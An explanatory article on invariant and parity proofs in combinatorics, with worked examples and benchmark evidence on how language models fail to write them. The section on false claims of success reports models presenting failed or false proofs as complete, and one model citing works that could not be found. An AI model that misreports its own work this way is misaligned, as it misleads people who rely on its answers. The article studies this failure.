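# How language models fail at invariant and parity proofs in combinatorics, and how to check such proofs

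## What an invariant proof has to establish

Combinatorics studies finite arrangements, such as tilings of a board or colourings of a ring of stones. Many of its problems ask whether a given set of moves can turn one arrangement into another. Trying every sequence of moves is usually hopeless, so the standard method is to look for an invariant, a quantity that no permitted move can change. If its value differs between the start and the goal, no sequence of moves leads from one to the other. School competitions, especially the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), often set such problems, and researchers use them to test large language models.

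Language models' answers repeatedly appeal to parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even, without giving the argument. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the rest. A model replies only, "By parity this is impossible." The conclusion is true, but the reply doesn't identify which number is odd or even, or explain why that number matters to the dominoes. The most obvious number, the count of remaining squares, is even, so it doesn't rule out a covering. The strongest models of 2026 write complete solutions to most olympiad problems, so findings about this fault hold for particular models at particular dates.

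### States, moves and invariants

A state is a configuration in a problem, such as a board, a position, or a set of counts. A move is a permitted change from one state to another, and a state is reachable if some sequence of moves leads to it from the starting state. An invariant is a quantity f that no move changes, so f(s) = f(t) whenever a move leads from s to t.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015), a textbook chapter for computer science students, gives about the smallest complete example. A robot starts at (0, 0) on an infinite grid and moves diagonally at each step, from (m, n) to (m ± 1, n ± 1). It can never reach (1, 0). Each of the four possible moves changes the sum m + n by 2, 0 or −2, so an even sum stays even. The robot starts with sum 0, but (1, 0) has sum 1. This is a parity argument, meaning one that depends on whether a number is odd or even.

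The step from "no single move" to "no sequence of moves" is mathematical induction, with the starting state as the base case and the check on a single move as the inductive step. The computer scientist Robert Floyd formulated the general principle in 1967 as a tool for verifying programs. The principle is trivial, so citing it proves little. In any particular problem, the work is to choose the quantity and then check it against the moves (the preservation step).

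Textbooks define "invariant" differently. Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024), in *Lecture 04* of a later version of the MIT course, use it for any property that holds in all reachable states, and call a property that survives each move a "preserved predicate". MIT OpenCourseWare objects to this use of "invariant" because it confuses what one wants to show with the method of showing it. The distinction matters when marking proofs. A model that writes "The sum is even wherever the robot can go" has only stated the theorem. It still has to do the step that proves it, which is to show that no move changes the parity of the sum.

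A quantity can seem invariant if only some of the moves are checked. Abel and colleagues give an example using the 8 puzzle, a 3 × 3 frame with eight numbered sliding tiles and one gap. The tiles start in order except that 8 comes before 7, and the task is to put those two in order. An inversion is a pair of tiles in which the larger number comes first when the tiles are read row by row, skipping the gap. A horizontal slide doesn't change the reading order, so it doesn't change the number of inversions. A vertical slide moves a tile past two others, and the first such slide can raise the number from 1 to 3. The parity of the number is invariant, because a vertical slide reverses the order of exactly two pairs, each adding or removing one inversion, so the total changes by 2, 0 or −2. The start has one inversion and the goal has none, so the goal is unreachable. Someone who had checked only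 the horizontal slides would have reached the same conclusion from the false claim that the number of inversions never changes.

The number of inversions is also useful when the task is to sort a row of letters by repeatedly swapping two neighbours that are out of order, because each swap lowers it by exactly one. A quantity that can change in only one direction is called a monovariant, and is mainly used to prove that a process stops. Lecture slides from Williams College allow a monovariant to stay the same for a while, whereas an olympiad training handout from TJHSST, a high school in Virginia, singles out the strict kind, which changes at every move. The difference matters because a process must stop if a bounded whole-number quantity changes at every move, always in the same direction. If the quantity can stay the same, the process could run forever through states that share a value.

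### The chessboard with two corners missing

The philosopher Max Black posed the domino problem in 1946, and it later became a test case for automated proof. Removing two of the board's 64 squares leaves 62, the number that 31 dominoes would cover. A tiling requires an even number of squares, and 62 is even, so the parity of the total doesn't show whether a tiling exists.

On some boards, counting the squares is enough to show that dominoes cannot tile the board. *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017) compares n × n boards with two opposite corners removed. If n is odd, n² − 2 is also odd, but dominoes always cover an even number of squares. "By parity" is therefore almost a complete proof for the 7 × 7 board, because the reader can fill in the one missing line. That line doesn't work for the 8 × 8 board, which has an even number of squares left (62), so the reader has to find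 a different idea.

The proof uses the colouring that a chessboard already has. With the rows and columns numbered from 1 to 8, a square is white if its row and column numbers have an even sum and black if the sum is odd. Adjacent squares have sums that differ by one, so a domino covers one white square and one black square however it is placed. The missing corners, (1, 1) and (8, 8), have sums 2 and 16, so both are white. A full board has 32 squares of each colour, so the damaged one has 32 black squares and 30 white. Thirty-one dominoes would have to cover 31 of each, so no tiling exists. *Tilings*, a survey by Ardila and Stanley, calls this a coloring argument.

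The tiling proof fits the pattern of states and moves if a state is a partly covered board and a move places one domino on two free adjacent squares. The quantity is the number of uncovered black squares minus the number of uncovered white squares. Each move covers one square of each color, so the difference doesn't change. It is 2 on the empty board and would be 0 on a fully covered one. Both values are even, so the parity of the difference isn't enough to prove that the tiling is impossible.

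The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd gave another proof that uses only odd and even numbers. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, and the reasoning repeats down the board. Each of the seven pairs of neighbouring rows therefore has an odd number of vertical dominoes across it, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same argument by columns makes the number of horizontal dominoes odd. The total number of dominoes would then be even, but it has to be 31. So "by parity" might refer to a count that fails, to the colouring, or to Winograd's argument, and a grader can't tell which the writer had in mind, or whether the writer had any argument in mind.

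The chessboard colouring does not settle every tiling problem. Ardila and Stanley ask whether 1 × 4 tiles can cover a 10 × 10 board. The area doesn't rule this out, since 100 is a multiple of 4. Neither does the chessboard colouring, since every tile covers two squares of each colour and the board has fifty of each. They use four colours instead. One suitable scheme colours a square according to whether its row number is odd or even and whether its column number is odd or even. Any tile then covers an even number of squares of every colour, while the board has 25 of each. This parity argument shows that no tiling exists, but the proof must first specify which squares to count.

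### The obligations of an impossibility proof

A proof by invariant that a target state is unreachable has five things to do:

1. Define the quantity, precisely enough that two readers would compute the same value for any state.
2. Prove that every permitted move preserves it, covering each kind of move.
3. Compute its value at the starting state.
4. Compute its value at the target state.
5. Conclude from the difference that the target is unreachable.

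A problem from the 1994 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how short a full proof can be. It appears in modified form in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of olympiad-level tests from Google DeepMind. A circle holds 101 numbered stones. Stone 101 is blue, the other odd-numbered stones are white and the even-numbered ones are red. A move repaints one stone in another of the three colours, and no two neighbours may ever match. The task is to prove that no sequence of moves leads to the same arrangement with red and white exchanged.

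The quantity is the number of places, going round the circle in numerical order, where a blue stone comes just before a white one, minus the number of places where a white stone comes just before a blue one. When a move repaints a stone, neither neighbour can have its old colour or its new one, so both neighbours have the third colour. A stone between two neighbours of the same colour adds one to both counts or nothing to either. This holds before and after the repainting, so the difference cannot change. At the start, blue stone 101 comes just before white stone 1, and no white stone comes just before a blue one, so the value is 1. In the target, white stone 100 comes just before blue stone 101, and stone 1 is red, so the value is −1. The two values differ, so no sequence of moves can reach the target. Luong and colleagues place this problem below IMO difficulty, yet none of the models they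 tested between July and September 2025 found any relevant invariant.

The second obligation raises the question of how much a proof may leave out. An MIT OpenCourseWare textbook gives a puzzle with a 9-gallon jug and a 3-gallon jug, where one may fill a jug, empty it, or pour it into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Nobody can end up with exactly 4 gallons in the big jug, because both jugs always hold a multiple of 3 gallons. The textbook writes out two of the six kinds of move and leaves the rest to the reader as just as easy. They are, because every resulting amount is 0, 3, 9, or a sum or difference of multiples of 3. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that graders have to use some judgement about whether a claim is supported in enough detail. A proof may leave out routine cases when the reader knows what property to check in them, but a bare "by parity" doesn't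 identify one.

The jugs also show that the second obligation has a weaker form. One gallon in the big jug is not a multiple of 3, but emptying the jug makes both amounts multiples of 3. So a move can make the property true, but never false. The proof needs only a property that holds at the start, stays true after every move and is false at the target.

### What a possibility claim needs

To prove that something can happen, it is enough to give a witness, meaning an explicit object or sequence of moves that achieves it. Such a proof needs no invariant. For example, we can prove that jugs of 5 and 3 gallons can measure out 4 gallons by listing the moves. We fill the big jug, pour from it into the small one until the small one is full, empty the small one, and pour the remaining 2 gallons into it. We then refill the big jug and top up the small one from it, which leaves 4 gallons in the big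 jug.

A witness may also be a recipe that works for a whole family of cases. Ardila and Stanley show that if one black square and one white square are removed from anywhere on a chessboard, dominoes can always cover the rest. Their proof uses a closed path that visits every square once, moving between adjacent squares, so the colours alternate along it. Removing the two squares leaves one or two stretches of path, each with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover end to end. The construction relies on the equal numbers of black and white squares, but that equality alone would not prove that a covering exists.

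With two squares of each colour gone, equal numbers of black and white squares no longer guarantee a tiling. The white corner (1, 1) has only two neighbours, the black squares (1, 2) and (2, 1). Remove both, along with the white squares (4, 4) and (5, 5). The board now has 30 squares of each colour, so the difference is 0, as a tiling requires, but no domino can cover the isolated corner. *Domino Tilings of the Torus* (2016) states the general result that equal numbers of each colour are necessary but not sufficient. The maths site Brilliant gives the same warning about a puzzle whose invariant rules out every even result but leaves open whether every odd result can occur. It is also easy to mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one in the chameleon puzzle, where colour counts matter only up to multiples of 3.

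For dominoes, there is a complete test. A theorem of Philip Hall implies that whenever dominoes cannot tile a region, some k squares of one colour have fewer than k neighbours between them. In the example just given, k is 1 because a single corner has no neighbours. Other tiles can lack such a test. Ardila and Stanley describe a family of tiling problems, some of them impossible, in which the tiles are triangles of three hexagons and no colouring argument can fully establish which problems have a solution. Failing to find an obstruction therefore does not prove that a tiling exists.

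Proofs that use monovariants can fail in a similar way, since showing that a process stops does not show where it stops. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's answer to a problem about a network of 2,019 people. If A is friends with B and C, who are not friends with each other, an event may make B and C friends and end A's friendship with both. The task is to prove that some sequence of events leaves everyone with at most one friend. The answer correctly states that each event lowers the number of friendships by one, but then wrongly claims that an event is always available as long as anyone has two friends. Three mutual friends who know nobody else are a counterexample, since each has two friends and no event can involve them. A proof has to show that some sequence avoids such dead ends, and the answer does not do this. The paper classifies the answer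 as "proposal without verification".

### Right answers without proofs

Chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer or as part of it. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers; OpenAI's o1 is an early example. Some developers hide the chain of thought, so graders normally see only the final write-up. If a model checked all the moves in its chain of thought but left the check out of the write-up, the proof still lacks its preservation step.

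Researchers grade the write-up in two ways. In final-answer grading, they check only the end result, which may be a number, a formula, or a yes or no. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, an ongoing test of models on new competitions, use a program to extract the answer and compare it with the known one. Luong and colleagues use another language model, which they explicitly instruct not to grade the reasoning.

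Proof graders mark the whole written argument, usually from 0 to 7 points, using a rubric that lists what earns or loses points on that problem. For proof competitions, Balunovic and colleagues have two human judges independently mark each anonymised solution. Scores tend to cluster at the two ends of the scale. The olympiad coach Evan Chen describes USAMO marking as a choice between "7-", for a solution with all the main ideas, and "0+", for one that lacks at least one of them. He says special cases and "lots of writing" earn 0.

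When a question asks whether something is possible, the two methods can disagree completely. A final-answer grader gives "By parity this is impossible" full marks, while a proof grader finds that it defines no quantity, checks no moves and compares no values. Luong and colleagues avoid yes-or-no questions in their final-answer test because a random guess would be right half the time. They changed one problem from asking whether any positive integer n has a certain property to asking for the smallest such n in a related equation, which a model is less likely to guess correctly.

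Asking for a number makes guessing harder but doesn't prevent it. Mahdavi and colleagues had people with olympiad or doctoral backgrounds read solutions to IMO shortlist problems written by five models from late 2024 and early 2025. On problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek's model answered 63.2% correctly, but none of those answers came with a fully correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 48.3% correctly, and 14.3% of those answers came with a correct solution. The problems came from all areas of olympiad mathematics, so these percentages do not measure invariant proofs in particular.

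A missing argument is harder to spot in several paragraphs of competent-looking mathematics than in a one-sentence answer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an elaborate argument in which a Gemini model uses a height function, which assigns a number to each point. The argument works only if certain paths do not cross and a certain ordering is consistent, but the model never checks either condition.

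## How often models' combinatorial proofs fail, and what is missing from them

Researchers usually test proof writing on new olympiads, whose problems are too recent to have been in the models' training data. Most models scored under 5% on one such contest in spring 2025, and by summer 2026 the best had full marks. But an olympiad has only six problems, drawn from several areas of mathematics, so a high total does not necessarily mean that a model can find and prove invariants. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on combinatorics alone. It tests models on 100 problems and sorts the failed proofs by type of error.

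### The contests of 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the problems of the 2025 USAMO, starting within hours of their release. They instructed the models to show every step and added, "It does not suffice to merely state the result." Each model tried each problem four times, for 264 solutions in total. The four judges had belonged to national IMO teams or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two judges independently marked each solution out of 7 points, using a scheme they had built from solutions on an olympiad forum. When marking the first six models' solutions, the judges did not know which model had written each one.

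Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%. No other model available before the problems became public reached 5%. Among those released later, an update of DeepSeek-R1 did best with 12.6 points, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 9.1 and 8.0. The remaining seven models wrote 168 solutions, and one earned full marks. The higher scorers got most of their points on the two easiest problems. Problem 6, a combinatorics problem, is to prove that a circle of cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets enough of what they like. No model averaged more than 0.6 points out of 7 on it.

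The judges also classified the first mistake in each failed solution as an error of logic, an unproven or false assumption, a wrong overall strategy (which they called a failure of creativity), or a slip in algebra or arithmetic. Errors of logic were the most common, and some closely resemble writing "by parity" without an argument. OpenAI's o3-mini often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. One solution by Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then used it for all indices. Models also checked a pattern in small cases and then asserted it in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges could not find, and did so in all four of its attempts at the cupcake problem.

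The public models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the July 2025 IMO scored below 40%. Unreleased systems did much better. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, which the IMO's president confirmed in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five. According to Zhang and colleagues, no model received any credit for the remaining problem, Problem 6.

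The task in that problem is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The answer is 2025 + 2√2025 − 3 = 2112. The ten models in ComBench, all newer, did not solve it either. One of them, Qwen3.6-35B, left the diagonal uncovered, which needs 2n − 2 tiles on an n × n grid, and gave the answer 4048. Its argument that fewer tiles would not work relied on "analysis of small cases" up to n = 4. But the formula already fails at n = 4, where it gives six tiles and five are enough. One 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four dominoes around it cover every square except (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 3).

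### The contests of 2026

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the second paper from the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 95.2% on the March 2026 USAMO. Three language models marked the solutions, then people reviewed every solution and changed almost none of the marks. GPT-5.5 lost less than one point out of 42 on average, so very little was missing from its proofs.

Other models scored much lower on the same problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 60.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%. The reviewers found that Qwen3.5-397B's solutions were often too short and left out important details. They consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow.

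By the July 2026 IMO, a general-purpose model could earn full marks without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model wrote four solutions to each problem and that a panel of three other models accepted all 24. The panel used rubrics that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. Human experts then graded one preselected solution per problem and gave each 7 out of 7.

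Official IMO graders marked a weaker system, and their marks show more about how proofs still fail. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built it from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. For each problem, the system generated 384 attempts, had models criticise them, and revised the most promising ones if none passed. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifier had given both failed proofs more than one point, and so did a separate jury of models after the contest. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the model graders share. They let the search run past the deadline, and after more than eight hours it found a better solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points.

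The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) uses a stricter standard, with 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any step the proof depends on is unproved, so a proof that uses an invariant without showing that it is preserved earns nothing. Claude Fable 5 still completed the contest. The weaker models tested failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs. The score of one of them, GLM 5.2, rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points when it ran in a different harness, the software that organises a model's attempts.

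Other teams also got high scores from cheaper or more open models. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 earned full marks with a workflow that reviews and revises failed attempts. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a vendor's own test with blind marking, reports 30 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and by late 2026 even the cheaper systems failed only a few problems per contest.

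### False claims of success

The models that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always presented their attempts as successful, whereas contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. Given the scores, most of the claims of success were false.

Better models still offered proofs of false statements in 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks models to prove 87 false statements, made by altering claims in the abstracts of recent research papers. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 just 4.5%. GPT-5.4 offered proofs of most of these false statements, even though it had written nearly perfect olympiad proofs.

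The rates on BrokenArXiv would probably not carry over to olympiad problems. Its statements come from current research, and the prompt asks models to prove statements that have no proof, whereas an olympiad problem that asks for a proof always has one. The rates do show that a model's claim to have finished a proof is weak evidence that it has.

### A hundred combinatorics problems

Zhang and colleagues took the problems in ComBench from olympiads held between 2000 and 2025, including 32 from the IMO. Ten models available by late May 2026 each wrote four solutions to every problem, 4,000 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the proofs using a rubric for each problem and a reference solution where one existed. The only possible scores were 7 for a complete proof, 6 for a nearly complete one, 1 for minimal progress and 0 for none.

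For half of the problems, the model also had to produce a witness, such as a colouring or a list of moves, in a fixed format. A program written for that problem checked it. If the witness failed, a proof score of 7 dropped to 6 and a 6 dropped to 1. Scores below 6 did not change, and a correct witness did not raise the score of a bad proof.

GPT-5.5 came first with an average of 65.4%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (60.3%), Kimi K2.6 (53.5%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (45.2%). None of the other six reached 25%. Scores varied a good deal with the type of problem:

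| Type of problem | Number | Average of all ten models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph theory | 11 | 59.6% | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Counting | 7 | 59.4% | 94.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| Extremal problems | 35 | 34.1% | 69.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Operations and strategies | 23 | 31.6% | 65.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Existence and construction | 24 | 22.9% | 48.1% (GPT-5.5) |

The "Operations and strategies" category is the closest match to the problems discussed here because it covers processes, transformations and invariants. It also includes games, so its scores don't measure success on invariant proofs alone. GPT-5.5 did about as well in this category as on the whole set. Existence problems were harder for the models than problems in this category.

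GPT-5.5's 65.4% is much lower than its 98.2% on the USAMO of the same spring. Part of the difference must come from the problems, since ComBench contains only combinatorics and includes many of the hardest olympiad questions. Eight of the problems without a witness task went unsolved in all forty attempts, including the cupcake problem from 2025. The scoring is also harsher, because a half-right proof gets 1 point rather than 3 or 4. The settings may matter too. The MathArena team ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, while Zhang and colleagues report only a temperature and a length limit.

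The same model often solved a problem on one try and failed on another. On the fifty construction problems, a strict success means a complete proof together with a witness that the program accepts. In four tries at each problem, GPT-5.5 had at least one strict success on 34 problems (68.0%) but succeeded all four times on only 21 (42.0%). On the 13 problems it solved only some of the time, a reader who saw one answer could have judged the model either way.

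### What the failed proofs lacked

Of the 4,000 solutions, 2,945 fell short of full marks for the proof. Zhang and colleagues gave each of these one main reason:

| Main reason | What it covers | Proofs | Share | GPT-5.5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | The central idea is absent | 1,213 | 41.2% | 85 |
| Wrong mathematical target | Proves a different statement or reaches a wrong value | 588 | 20.0% | 32 |
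| Format or unscored | Nothing the grader could mark | 324 | 11.0% | 0 |
| False lemma | Relies on a false or unsupported claim | 290 | 9.8% | 23 |
| Faulty induction | The base case, the step or the preserved property is wrong | 202 | 6.9% | 14 |
| Unjustified leap | Asserts a crucial step without enough reason | 144 | 4.9% | 8 |
| Incomplete case analysis | Leaves out necessary cases | 114 | 3.9% | 9 |
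| Other mathematical error | Anything rarer | 70 | 2.4% | 3 |

A proof that names an invariant but does not establish it could fall under three of these labels. It rests on a false lemma if some move changes the quantity, makes an unjustified leap if it asserts without argument that every move preserves the quantity, and has an incomplete case analysis if it checks only some kinds of move. These three labels together cover 548 proofs, fewer than half as many as the 1,213 that lacked the central idea. If problems that need an invariant follow the general pattern, models fail to find the invariant more often than they name one and leave it unproved.

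That inference is loose. The definition of a missing core mechanism mentions extremal choices, bijections and principles of construction as well as invariants, and the published counts do not separate them. The line between the labels is also unclear, since a grader might reasonably label a bare "by parity" a missing mechanism rather than an unjustified leap.

GPT-5.5 failed in the same way as the weaker models. Of its 174 incomplete proofs, 85 (49%) lacked the core mechanism, and only 8 had an unjustified leap as their main fault. The weaker models therefore do not explain the result, although the six lowest scorers wrote 70% of the failed proofs.

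Nobody has published an error rate for the labels that give each proof's reason for failure, because the human audit covered only the scores. The reviewers checked a sample of 50 marks, five for each model. They accepted 45, thought four debatable and rejected one. The scores may still be somewhat too high. When Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the 2026 USAMO for *Beyond Benchmarks*, it gave 66.1% to Claude Opus 4.6 and 85.7% to its own solutions. After human review, the final scores were 47.0% and 74.4%. If its marks were as inflated on ComBench, more than 2,945 of the proofs were incomplete.

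### A pattern that the answer never specifies

GPT-5.5's answer to Problem 6 of the 2022 IMO shows how small the gap can look in an otherwise good proof. The numbers from 1 to n² are placed in the cells of an n × n board. A valley is a cell whose number is smaller than all its neighbours' numbers. An uphill path starts at a valley and moves through adjacent cells with increasing numbers, and a valley alone counts as a path. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of uphill paths.

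GPT-5.5 correctly proved that there are at least 2n(n − 1) + 1 uphill paths. For any two adjacent cells, some uphill path ends with the step from the smaller number to the larger, and the board has 2n(n − 1) pairs of adjacent cells. A path consisting of a single valley adds one more.

GPT-5.5 then had to show that some board has exactly this many. The plan was to remove a set of cells, no two of them adjacent, so that the remaining cells form a tree (connected, with no loops). The numbers can then increase outwards along the tree, with the largest ones in the removed cells. This works if such a set exists. GPT-5.5 asserted that one always does, by "the standard zig-zag deletion pattern", which deletes one cell from each 2 × 2 square so that the rest forms a tree, without specifying which cells to delete.

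That description fits patterns that fail as well as patterns that work. On a 3 × 3 board, the centre belongs to all four 2 × 2 squares, so deleting it alone removes one cell from each, but the other eight cells form a loop. Deleting the middle cells of the top and bottom rows also removes one cell from each square, and leaves a tree.

On boards of 4 × 4 or larger, no pattern fits the description if each 2 × 2 square loses exactly one cell. For the remaining cells to form a tree, the number of neighbours minus one, summed over the deleted cells, must equal (n − 1)², which is also the number of 2 × 2 squares. A deleted corner contributes 1 to this sum and lies in one square, any other edge cell contributes 2 and lies in two, and an interior cell contributes 3 but lies in four. Because each square loses exactly one cell, the number of squares containing each deleted cell must also add up to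 (n − 1)², so no interior cell can be deleted. But boards of this size have a 2 × 2 square made up entirely of interior cells, and that square would lose none.

Suitable sets do exist. On the 4 × 4 board, deleting (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (1, 4) and (4, 1) leaves a single path of eleven cells. This removes two cells from the middle square. Read more loosely, GPT-5.5's phrase could mean at least one cell from each square, but that condition rules out only the smallest loops and leaves the reader to work out the rest.

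The model grader gave the proof 6 points, because the rubric for this problem counts a proof with a gap in justifying the construction as nearly complete. The program rejected the witness that GPT-5.5 supplied separately, and the score fell to 1. None of the ten models' forty attempts at this problem combined a complete proof with a valid witness.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a similar appeal on a problem from the 2020 USAMO. Given 100 different pairs of non-negative whole numbers, the task is to find the maximum number of couples of them, (a, b) and (c, d), that can satisfy |ad − bc| = 1. The model's proof treated each such couple as a link in a network and called it "well known" that the network is a tree. A tree on 100 points has 99 links, so the model answered 99. The correct answer is 197. The proof confused the network with a well-known tree built from the same pairs. Checking (1, 0), (0,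 1) and (1, 1) would have exposed the mistake, because they are all linked to one another and form a loop, which a tree can't contain.

### An invariant that does not behave as claimed

Kimi K2.6's answer to Problem 3 of the 2021 USAMO fully qualifies as a failed invariant proof. The game starts with an empty n × n board. Each move either places three stones in an L shape on empty squares or clears a full row or column. The task is to find every n for which the board can become empty again, and the answer is the multiples of 3.

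For multiples of 3, the model described a sequence of moves, which the checking program accepted as a witness. For all other n, it needed an obstruction. It labelled the columns 0, 1, 2, repeating, and counted the stones under each label as N₀, N₁ and N₂. It correctly stated that placing an L adds two stones to one column and one to the next, so the three counts change by (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 2).

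The model then claimed that each of the differences N₀ − N₁, N₁ − N₂ and N₂ − N₀ "increases by exactly 1" with every placement. They cannot all increase, because they always add up to zero. If a placement changes (N₀, N₁, N₂) by (2, 1, 0), the differences change by 1, 1 and −2. Each difference does increase by 1 modulo 3, since 1 and −2 leave the same remainder on division by 3, but the proof does not use this weaker statement.

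The model also contradicted itself about the other moves. It first wrote that clearing a row leaves the differences unchanged, and later that clearing a row changes them by non-zero amounts. The first claim is false when n is not a multiple of 3, because the labels then do not occur equally often in a row. Partway through, the model wrote that its equations gave "no contradiction yet". It ended by claiming that adding them "forces" n to be a multiple of 3, but it did not do the addition.

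The grader gave the proof 1 point. Final-answer grading would have given it full marks, because the multiples of 3 are the right answer.

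## Claiming that every move preserves the quantity

Kimi K2.6 went wrong at the preservation step. Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO is short enough to show everything this step requires. It also has a quantity that looks invariant but isn't, and a true invariant whose description is almost the same.

Luxembourg proposed the problem, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026). A blackboard holds 2026 integers, all greater than 1 and not necessarily different. In a move, Confucius picks two integers m and n from different places on the board, both greater than 1. He replaces them with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and with lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n), where lcm is the least common multiple. He continues as long as a move is possible. Part (a) is to prove that, whatever he chooses, he stops after finitely many moves with exactly one integer M greater than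 1 on the board. Part (b) is to prove that M does not depend on his choices.

### A false invariant

Some moves change the gcd of all the numbers on the board, though it is an obvious candidate for the invariant because each move writes a gcd. On a board with just 12 and 18, the gcd is 6 and the lcm is 36, so the move turns them into 6 and 6, and the gcd of the board stays 6. The two 6s have gcd 6 and lcm 6, so the next move turns them into 6 and 1, and the gcd of the board drops to 1.

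Someone who tested only the first move would have seen the quantity stay the same, and would even have predicted M correctly, because the process does end with a 6. Starting from 4 and 8 shows the mistake. The board becomes 4 and 2, then 2 and 2, then 2 and 1, so M is 2, although the gcd was 4 at the start.

The gcd of the board can fall because a move can lower the smallest exponent of a prime. Suppose a prime has exponents a and b in the two numbers, with a no larger than b. Its exponent in their gcd is a. The move changes the exponents to a and b − a, and b − a can be smaller than a.

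### The true invariant, with the necessary sentences marked

Every move does preserve the gcd of the exponents. Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, uses this invariant and calls the problem "essentially a 2026-number Euclidean algorithm". The Euclidean algorithm finds the gcd of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The proof below uses the same invariant but a different argument for why the moves stop. Italics mark each sentence whose omission would leave a gap in the proof.

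Fix a prime p. For each number on the board, take the exponent of p in its prime factorisation, or 0 if p does not divide it, and let g be the gcd of these 2026 exponents, where gcd(x, 0) = x. Suppose a move uses m and n, in which p has exponents a and b. The move is symmetric in m and n, so we may assume that a ≤ b. The exponent of p is a in gcd(m, n) and b in lcm(m, n), so the new numbers have exponents a and b − a. Any whole number that divides a and b also divides b − a, and any that divides a and b − a also divides b, so gcd(a, b) = gcd(a, b − a). The other 2024 exponents stay the same, so the move does not change g.

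Now let T be the number of prime factors on the whole board, counted with repetition, plus the number of integers greater than 1. For any prime, the two exponents add up to a + b before the move and to b after it. *If gcd(m, n) > 1, then a is positive for at least one prime, so the board loses at least one prime factor, while the number of integers greater than 1 cannot rise, because m and n were both greater than 1 already.* *If gcd(m, n) = 1, the new numbers are 1 and mn, so the number of prime factors stays the same and the number of integers greater than 1 falls by one.* *Every move therefore lowers T, which is a non-negative whole number, so Confucius must eventually stop.*

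Confucius stops only when the board has fewer than two integers greater than 1. At least one always remains, because a move that produces a gcd of 1 also produces mn, which is greater than 1. So exactly one is left, which proves part (a). On the final board, the exponents of p are its exponent in M and 2025 zeros, so g is the exponent of p in M. No move changes g, so this exponent equals the gcd of the starting exponents, whatever moves he chose. The same holds for every prime, and these exponents determine M, which proves part (b).

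For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and the exponents of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have gcd 1, so M is 2 × 3 = 6. For 4 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 3, which also have gcd 1, so M is 2.

The false claim "the gcd of the numbers never changes" is as easy to write as the true claim "the gcd of the exponents never changes". Only the line about a and b − a in the proof distinguishes them. A write-up that just defines g and calls it "clearly invariant" is correct, but it gives the reader no more reason to believe the claim than the same sentence about the numbers would.

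The stopping argument also needs both of its cases. Counting the integers greater than 1 is not enough, because the move from 12 and 18 to 6 and 6 keeps that count at two, and counting prime factors is not enough either, because the move from 4 and 9 to 1 and 36 keeps that count at four. Chen observes that a move with gcd 1 permanently adds a 1 to the board, and that any other move lowers the product of all the numbers. He leaves the reader to notice that a move with gcd 1 doesn't raise the product, which is a fair omission in notes he describes as terser than official solutions.

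He also doesn't explain in his notes why an integer greater than 1 must survive. This is easy to prove, but the problem asks for it. Without it, the stopping argument shows only that at most one such integer is left, so the board could still end up all 1s.

A proof that assumes a ≤ b can miss a case. We may assume this for one prime at a time, but not for all primes at once with the same m and n. Of 12 and 18, for instance, 12 has the larger exponent of 2 but the smaller exponent of 3. Assuming a ≤ b for every prime means assuming that m divides n, which excludes the first move of the example.

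### Examples and proposals in place of a check

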